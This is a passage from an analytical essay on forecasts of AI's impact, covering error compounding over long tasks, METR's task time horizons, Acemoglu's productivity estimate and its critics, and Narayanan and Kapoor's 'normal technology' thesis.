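Halving the per-step error rate e therefore doubles the length. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% accuracy, the same chance extends to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. On a test of single steps, the 99.9% model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher than the 99% model.

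Someone could defend LeCun's formula by counting only errors that the model can't recover from, but then there is no reason to think e is anywhere near 1%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, thinks the real question is whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that can check their work. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an error. A model that first writes 17 may still be right if it later corrects its answer to 19.

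The evidence on whether e is constant is mixed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. If only those tokens could make an answer wrong, 1,000 tokens would contain 50 to 100 risky ones, and a 1% error rate on each would give a 37% to 61% chance of a correct answer. But *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then falls faster than exponentially.

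### An experiment with running totals

Sinha's group tested how long models can carry out a plan without making a mistake. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best model in the first experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors on later turns, and larger models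 did too. This is worse than LeCun's formula assumes, because one error makes the next more likely.

Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

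These reasoning models still write one token at a time, so developers greatly reduced the problem without the change of architecture that LeCun thought necessary. However, he could fairly call reinforcement learning on long chains of thought a major redesign of the training. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

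### How METR measures longer work

METR tests AI agents, which are models with tools for acting on a computer, on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve of the success rate against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to work that takes a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes sooner.

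METR (2026) published these estimates in January with an enlarged set of tasks. (It corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its later figures differ somewhat.)

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
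| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the new tasks, it doubled every 131 days measured from 2023 and every 89 days measured from 2024.

If the failure rate per minute of human work is constant, GPT-4 had an 18% chance of failing in each minute and Opus 4.5 had about a 0.2% chance. That is a ninetyfold drop in under three years, so e has fallen very fast on this kind of work. Part of the reason is that newer models recover better from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, compared transcripts from an older GPT-4 model and a newer model. It found that the newer one adapted much better to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

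The horizons are easy to overinterpret. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR also timed people who were new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

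### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord's first explanation of METR's results has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that each agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for every minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would make sense if long tasks were made up of smaller ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task.

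A constant rate also fixes how far the horizon shrinks when an employer wants more reliability. The 80% horizon should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and every further nine divides the length by ten. With a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine takes about two more years. Work that needs 99.9999% reliability would lag by about twelve years. A need for reliability can therefore delay automation considerably, but on this model it delays most work by years rather than decades, provided the trend continues.

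The observed gap between 50% and 80% horizons is larger than a constant error rate would produce. METR's original paper reported 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. A constant error rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

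### Why the gap might be so wide

Agents may fail mostly near the start of a task. Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate declined for every model. After this analysis, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) gives up the assumption of a constant rate. If the rate declines, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. This doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5, though. Its estimated rate declines about as fast as other models' rates, which puzzled Ord, and he suspects that the data are too noisy to show much about one model. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. At the bottom of that range, 27 minutes would be about a quarter of the horizon.

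Another possibility is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR ran the agent six times on each task and found that, for tasks near GPT-5's horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can widen the gap between an agent's 80% and 50% horizons, even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, or 18% of its 50% horizon of about two hours. Failures on the hard tasks soon bring the overall success rate below 80%, but it then stays near 50% for a long time because the agent still completes most of the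 easy tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success curves of the kinds Hamilton and METR fitted can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. He tries to separate the two explanations with repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be exactly as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the rate falls during the task, two fresh starts should be at least as hard as one long run, because the second start repeats the risky early period. Zhao finds no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models on METR's original tasks, he finds some evidence against a rate that falls or stays constant.

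That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, in particular that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. On METR's newer tasks, the evidence disappears if the analysis includes only those with measured human times. Zhao's paper is also a new preprint by a single author, who relied heavily on AI for the mathematics and code.

If failures are mostly bad luck, running the agent again will often help. If the agent always fails on some tasks, running it again won't help, but an employer can learn which tasks to give it. Neither approach makes an agent dependable on unfamiliar work where errors are expensive and hard to notice. Ord warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

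### LeCun's wider case

Reliability on long tasks is still a weak point, and LeCun was right to draw attention to it. But his broader case against language models doesn't depend on (1 − e)^n. He thinks intelligent systems need a world model, which predicts how an action would change a situation. The system could then search for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. His Harvard slides use the example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris. To get there he has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street.

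He thinks such models have to learn mainly from the senses. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text. But most of what a child sees from one moment to the next is nearly identical, so a byte of vision probably contains much less new information than a byte of text. LeCun also points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. His argument is a missing-ingredient argument, and it needs all five premises of that form, including that nothing else can replace a world model. The slides also listed the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things language models are not good for. In METR's transcripts, tool use improved greatly within about a year.

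LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he called large language models a dead end. He also rejects fears about AI, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he thinks Anthropic's Dario Amodei is "deluded".

These claims don't commit LeCun to predicting decades of slow progress. He wrote in his 2024 slides that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, but he gave no date. If he is right that language models are a dead end, the date depends on how long it takes to make world models work, which no one can estimate from the compounding formula.

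## Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain in ten years

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize that year, estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists usually use it to measure technology's contribution to growth. Acemoglu started with work that AI can already speed up and calculated what the savings would be worth to the whole US economy.

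Acemoglu calculated the 0.66% by adding up savings on tasks that people already do, using evidence about the AI systems of roughly 2023. The figure covers much less than AI's total effect on the economy by the mid-2030s, though people often quote it as a forecast of that.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem converts savings on individual tasks into a gain for the whole economy. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 10% of what it costs an economy to produce everything, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce as much as before with 2% fewer resources, because 20% of 10% is 2%. In general,

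gain in TFP = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on them.

The saving counts the same whether it comes from replacing a bookkeeper or helping one work faster. Wages, prices and jobs will shift afterwards, but economists can ignore those shifts when the improvement is small. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere gains or loses almost nothing.

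The theorem is a good check on overly optimistic estimates. Even a tool that halves the time people spend on email would produce a gain of only 2% if email makes up 4% of all costs.

It is also an approximation for small changes, and would be a poor guide to an economy in which AI did nearly all the work, for which economists have other models. The savings in Acemoglu's calculation are small enough for the approximation to be accurate, so whether his estimate is right depends on the numbers he puts in and the effects he leaves out.

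### From 20% of tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu needed to know how much work AI would affect and how much it would save. He estimated that AI could do or help with 20% of US work, measured by wages, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of that:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of all work.

For the saving, he took 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for only 53.5% of total costs in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by less:

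0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%.

Multiplying the two results gives the estimate:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. He calls a task easy if people can reliably tell whether it went well and a simple rule connects what they did to the result. Boiling an egg is easy, but diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because many conditions could cause it and there is no large, reliable collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI system would have to learn mostly from what doctors usually do, so it would tend to perform like an average doctor.

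Acemoglu sorted 4,089 tasks into easy and hard, using a mixture of hand-coding and machine learning, and found that easy tasks made up about 73% of the exposed work. He classified keeping equipment service records as almost certainly easy and interviewing credit card applicants as probably hard. For hard tasks he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half of what one experiment had found in customer service. The 7% is a guess, and he acknowledges that nobody can know the real figure yet. It lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 0.53%.

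GDP should rise by more than TFP because firms also invest more. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years. With a large investment boom, the range is 1.4% to 1.56%. He prefers TFP as a guide to welfare because people give up consumption to fund the extra investment.

### Where the inputs came from

The 20% comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues first published in 2023. They had GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and compared its ratings with those given by humans. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) describes their test as whether AI would halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Acemoglu used a more detailed index from the same project, which estimates how much of each task AI could do, and counted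 only the tasks where that estimate was more than half.

These ratings account for software that developers might later build on top of language models, but not for much better models.

The 27% is the average result of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports, and those with ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave some of its customer service staff an AI tool. Those staff resolved problems about 14% faster, though the best fifth didn't improve. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster, because the task was narrow and the tool had been trained on plenty of similar code. Including it would raise his estimate from 0.66% to 0.89%. He also ignored quality, which rose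 by 18% in the writing experiment.

The 23% figure is the least relevant to the question. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when it would be cheaper for a firm to build a computer vision system, which interprets images, than to keep paying people to do the same visual tasks.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't gone bad takes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera system that took over the checking could save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages. In the base case, building the system costs $1,765,000 in engineering alone, and maintaining it costs $242,840 a year, so the bakery would lose money by automating the checks. Across US businesses outside farming, they found that firms could save money by automating visual tasks that account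 for 23% of the wages paid for such tasks.

Svanberg and colleagues calculated this figure "at today's costs", but Acemoglu presents it as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues consider falling costs separately, and expect that these could speed up adoption.

Applying the 23% to language models is a further stretch. Visual tasks account for only 1.6% of US pay, and Acemoglu extends the result to tasks that account for 20%. He says this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no better source. *Brookings' The last mile problem in AI* supports him, arguing that vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects. Both often need expensive adaptation to a particular business. For example, a law firm that wants AI to use its files has to connect the AI to them, test the result and keep client information safe.

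The similarity is limited, though, because a language model is already a general tool. The bakery's owner can use a chatbot to write a job advertisement without hiring an engineer. Svanberg's group also modelled only systems that fully replace a person on a task, while Acemoglu's estimate also includes systems that only help. A system can help someone write faster without being able to do the job alone.

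Four of the five researchers behind the original study worked on a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which allowed firms to automate part of a task. The team found that work accounting for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks would be worth automating if each firm had to build its own system. The share would rise sharply if every firm with the same task could use one service, because thousands of customers would split the development costs. Language models are much closer to this second case.

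Li and colleagues also give a reason to expect savings to stay limited for a long time. Raising a system's accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost far more than reaching good accuracy, so firms will often let AI do part of a task and pay people to do the rest. They think this arrangement will often be permanent, even where full automation is technically possible.

### What the estimate leaves out

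Acemoglu says his estimate excludes improvements to work that machines already do, such as better control of industrial robots, because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks. He also leaves out new products and new kinds of work. He excludes AI's effect on science because he considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years.

Acemoglu calls his numbers suggestive and asks readers to treat them with great caution. He accepts that a rapid transformation can't be completely ruled out, though he doesn't study one. He also gives reasons the true gain might be smaller. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and reorganising a firm around a new technology is slow and expensive. One study he cites suggests that the benefits of digital technologies may take 20 years to show up clearly.

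People often leave out these limits when they repeat the number. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu wrote that AI could "meaningfully" affect only about 4.6% of US tasks within a decade. That is a stronger claim than saying AI would be profitable for 4.6% of tasks under a borrowed cost model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, described a gain of roughly 0.55% as what AI "will actually deliver" over the next decade, presenting the figure as a forecast of the technology's total effect.

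Read that way, the estimate depends on several premises that the calculation doesn't test: that AI won't become much better or cheaper to use, that the costs of vision systems are a fair guide to the costs of language models, and that the excluded effects are small. Even if they all hold, the estimate covers only ten years, so someone who expects transformative AI in 2036 or 2045 could accept every number in it.

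### What Cowen and Tabarrok object to

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the method as well as the number. In *Marginal Revolution's The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he compares AI to international trade, where much of the benefit comes from new goods and from the closure of the least productive firms. Acemoglu's basic model has only one good, so it cannot include new products, and the calculation omits gains from customers moving to better firms. Cowen thinks the estimated gains are small because Acemoglu assumes AI will not do new things.

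Acemoglu concedes that new tasks and products were important for earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, and that they could add more than the savings he counts. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because the AI industry concentrates on automation and advertising, and because good new uses may need new policies and institutions. The first reason justifies giving no estimate for them. The other two are predictions about what companies and governments will do, and he offers little evidence for them.

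Acemoglu is less cautious about estimating the effects of harmful new products than of useful ones, for which he gives no number. Using a study of how much students would pay to get everyone they know off TikTok and Instagram, he makes what he calls a very speculative calculation in which AI adds 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. The 0.66% estimate does not include this result.

Cowen has no estimate either, but he is confident that the gains from new tasks will be large. New tasks may improve people's lives as much as he expects without raising TFP much, because official statistics miss much of the value of new products, especially free ones. He mentions that people already enjoy the chatbot service Character.ai. If millions of people enjoy talking to a free chatbot, they are better off, but measured productivity may barely change.

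Cowen asks what counts as the new science that the paper excludes. If better software engineering counts, the paper leaves out something AI is already improving, and if it doesn't, the scope of the exclusion is unclear. He adds that a ten-year limit would be misleading if most of the gains arrived in years 10 to 15.

Maxwell Tabarrok makes some of the same points in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, but his best criticism is that Acemoglu dismisses improvements to existing automation in a sentence. Electricity, machine tools and better steel brought very fast growth mostly by improving processes that firms had already mechanised. The methods behind language models are also useful for training robots, driving cars and detecting card fraud. Tabarrok thinks the calculation would be pretty good under a title such as "Cost Savings From Extensive-Margin AI Automation", where "extensive-margin" refers to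 tasks that pass from people to machines.

He also objects to assuming that results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will hold for ten years. He asks how many lists of exposed jobs from 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, which were near the top a few years later. This is a good argument against treating the 20% as stable, though it doesn't show how fast the share will grow.

### Which input matters most

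The table applies Acemoglu's formula to other inputs, only as an illustration. The 11%, 36%, 49% and 50% come from the studies above, but the 80% and 100% are invented.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Profitable share is 11%, as in the follow-up | 0.32% |
| Labour saving is 36%, including the programming experiment | 0.89% |
| Profitable share is 49% | 1.4% |
| Exposed share is 50% | 1.7% |
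| Labour saving is 80% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share is 100% | 2.9% |
| Exposed share is 50%, profitable share is 100% and labour saving is 80% | 21% |

Svanberg and colleagues got the 49% for a bare-bones system with free data and computing and a small engineering team. The 50% is their summary of Eloundou's finding about tasks that language models could at least partly automate, a looser standard than Acemoglu's.

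Raising the profitable share to 100% has the largest effect of any single change in the table. Raising the exposed share to 100% would increase the estimate slightly more, to 3.3%, but much of the economy's work is physical and a language model can't do it. The profitable share also has the least evidence behind it. Published values for vision systems range from 11% to 49% when each firm builds its own, which gives estimates between 0.32% and 1.4%, and the share could be higher still for a service that everyone uses.

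Only several changes together can make the result large, as with the ten-step forecast of transformative AGI. The 21% in the last row is about 2% a year, well above the usual growth of US TFP. Hulten's theorem is also imprecise for a change this large.

The inputs are also likely to increase together. A more capable model can do more tasks and save more time on each, and it needs less adaptation before a firm can use it profitably. If each of the three inputs doubled, the gain would be eight times as large, or 5.3%.

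### What happens if AI improves

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured how much more productive people are at work when they use better language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Tasks took about 8% less time with a model released a year later, and 6.3% less with a model trained with ten times as much computation.

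Merali put these results into Acemoglu's framework and estimated that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, or 30 times the original estimate, provided AI stays cheap to run.

Faster work on the same tasks could not produce a 20% gain in Acemoglu's formula. Suppose AI saves 27% of the time at first, and the time that remains shrinks by 8% a year for ten years. The saving then reaches 68%. Applied to 4.6% of all work, it raises TFP by only 1.7%. Even with that saving, firms would have to expand their profitable use of AI to about 55% of all work to reach a 20% gain.

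The experiment also gives reasons for caution. AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, though participants had only a basic chatbot for this. Newer models produced better work on their own, but people who used them did not hand in better work than people who used older ones. They seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. This partly supports Acemoglu, because it shows that a better model doesn't automatically make a worker more productive. The 8% trend also covers about three years, and nobody knows whether it will last for ten.

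### Other estimates

Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize a year after Acemoglu, and Simon Bunel applied the same formula in 2024 with their own reading of the research. Their median estimate was a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's 0.66% covers a whole decade, or about 0.066 points a year. Their median is therefore about ten times his estimate, which is just below the bottom of their range.

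Researchers at the OECD also built on this approach in 2024. Their estimates for the US ranged from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP a year, and the higher ones assumed both wider adoption and more capable AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed that the savings on each task would grow over time. It still estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity and GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and almost 3% by 2055.

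In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. The bank assumed that generative AI would reach a certain level of ability and that firms would adopt it widely, and it counted the ten years from that adoption. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year. The company had Claude judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, which suggested time savings of about 80%. It then assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI of that quality over ten years.

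| Estimate | Effect in the US | Does AI become more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.06 points of TFP a year | Only through new software for existing models |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% higher productivity by 2035 | Yes, through growing savings |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year | In the higher estimates |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 points a year | The formula has no separate term for it |
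| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points of labour productivity a year | Up to an assumed level |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 points of labour productivity a year | No |
| Merali, 2025 | About 20% in ten years | Yes |

Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and it rises faster than TFP when firms also invest in more equipment. The fairest comparison is therefore with Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain, which is at most 0.16 points a year, and Anthropic's figure is still more than ten times as large.

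Anthropic's estimate also holds AI's abilities fixed, so that assumption alone does not produce a small estimate. Anthropic's number is larger mainly because it assumes much larger time savings and much wider use. It is probably too high for the AI of 2025, because people mostly bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well, the calculation omits the time they spend checking its answers, and Anthropic sells the product. But Acemoglu's number is probably too low even for the AI of 2023, because he applies the cost of custom-built camera systems to tools that millions of customers share.

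### The argument for holding AI's abilities fixed

Acemoglu has a good reason to measure what existing AI systems save. A forecast that includes future improvements in AI requires guesses about how fast the models will get better, how much that will help people at work, and how quickly firms will respond. Each guess can be badly wrong, and an enthusiast can choose all three to reach any result. Acemoglu's approach gives a number that others can check and update. He thinks a simple framework of this kind "can discipline our thinking", and it does, because anyone who expects a 10% gain has to say which tasks will become cheaper and by how much.

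This is a good reason to publish the estimate as a baseline, but not much of a reason to use it as a forecast. Assuming no improvement for ten years is also a guess, and an unlikely one given how far AI has come since 2023. Acemoglu acknowledged that a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizeable difference. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that he also named AI that could discover new materials, drugs or services as another development that could matter.

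His estimate has barely changed since. In the April 2024 draft it was 0.71%, or 0.55% after the adjustment for hard tasks. In the version published in the 2025 volume of *Economic Policy*, the figures were 0.66% and 0.53%. In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported a gain of about 0.55%, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and raising GDP by 1% to 1.5%. If that still describes the next ten years, the period now runs to 2036, while the main evidence dates from 2023 or earlier. Either two years of better models made no difference to the estimate, or the calculation has not taken them into account.

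In the same interview, Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubts AI is close to it. He thinks current models do badly at too much real work because they can't read a room or connect ideas from different fields, and that the gap between demonstrations and reliable professional work is wider than companies suggest. His original calculation did not depend on these views.

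This makes his forecast a version of the missing-ingredient argument. It now depends on how soon AI will acquire those abilities, which can't be determined through economics. His argument also leaves out the large range of outcomes between 0.55% and a transformation. The OECD's estimates don't require anything like AGI, yet they are roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's 0.06 percentage points a year.

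### Measured productivity so far

National statistics cannot yet settle the dispute because they don't separate AI's effect on productivity from other causes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour outside farming rose by 2.3% in 2024, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The difference is several times larger than the effect Acemoglu expects from AI in a year. But productivity also grew quickly at times before language models existed, and the aftermath of the pandemic was still changing where and how people worked.

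The figures also fluctuate too much for a small effect to show. In 2025, output per hour fell in the first quarter and then grew at an annual rate of almost 5% in the third. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds about 0.06 percentage points to TFP growth in a typical year. Nobody could detect that in data that routinely move by whole percentage points, so the statistics might never confirm his estimate even if it is exactly right.

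Normal-looking productivity growth is therefore weak evidence for Acemoglu's estimate, since it fits anything from no effect to a few tenths of a point a year. It is better evidence against the largest forecasts, because an extra 1.5 points a year would leave output per hour about 8% above its old trend after five years, which would be hard to miss. But Goldman Sachs could reply that its ten years begin only once firms have widely adopted AI, and Anthropic's estimate also depends on adoption that hasn't happened yet. A few more years of ordinary growth would count against either forecast only if most firms were by then using AI for a large part of their work.

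## Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as normal technology

Acemoglu's estimate is small partly because he holds AI's abilities fixed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast slow change without making that assumption. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the technology improves very quickly, because most of the limits on its impact lie outside the AI system.

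Some readers have misunderstood the title. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter about as much. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI may change the world on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. So even if they are right about the pace, AI could still be transformative in the sense used here.

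Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay states a worldview that is partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction and partly advice. They present it as the median outcome and give no probabilities. That makes it harder to test than the ten-step estimate or Acemoglu's 0.66%, although a few of their predictions are specific enough to check.

### Four stages and what slows each one

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society. People benefit or suffer when someone puts an AI system to use, not when a laboratory develops it. The guide splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, so the chain has four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides.

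| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Cost, hardware and researchers' attachment to popular ideas |
| Development of products | An AI code editor | Unreliability and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Laws, company structures and the difficulty of acting together |

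On invention, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and may be crowding around a single design again. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. But they say their argument holds even if progress in methods speeds up without bound.

Their example for products is the social media feed. The models that select what people see have become more general over the years, but engineers still code the business rules, the interface and other parts by hand, which can total about a million lines.

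As evidence that early adoption is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's reasoning models nearly a year after the first release. Habits do change slowly, but what happened next supports their critics. Use of reasoning rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, so a single product change removed a barrier that had seemed to come from users themselves.

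Institutions offer the best examples of long delays in adoption. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the people involved know its drawbacks.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new ability takes two years to develop, three years to turn into products, five years for people to learn to use and fifteen years for institutions to reorganise around, for a total of 25 years. If development were instant, the process would still take 23 years. If more capable AI also halved the other three stages, it would take 11.5. The forecast therefore depends much less on how fast AI improves than on whether better AI shortens the stages after invention.

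Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is almost a tautology, and that anyone who shares their causal picture already accepts it. That is true of the claim that AI has to be in use before it changes anything. But someone can accept every step in that picture and still think society will complete them all in five years. To conclude that it will take decades, Narayanan and Kapoor need further premises about real work, safety and human control.

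### The premises behind "decades"

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate AI's usefulness because they judge it by benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI systems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Tasks that are easier to score are also less like the work professionals do. For example, it is easy to check whether a model has sorted legal requests into the right categories, but much harder to mark a legal filing, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy.

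METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, which supports this premise. The premise is a good reason not to infer mass automation from exam results. But it can't establish that change will be slow, because a test that is a poor measure of real work doesn't show that AI is bad at that work.

The next two premises concern learning. In domains such as chess, a system can play itself millions of times and become superhuman within hours. But where mistakes hurt people, developers have to expand real-world testing cautiously, which is why self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. An AI system would also have to learn organisations' unwritten know-how separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much it can transfer between them.

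The fourth premise is that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

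Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. When AI takes over a task, the price of that task falls, and people move to work that AI can't yet do. More and more of that work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They think market forces will drive this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That is plausible while the AI is less reliable than the people checking it. If it became more reliable, the same forces would encourage firms to remove the checks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger jobs from end to end, but they expect the added risk to hold firms back.

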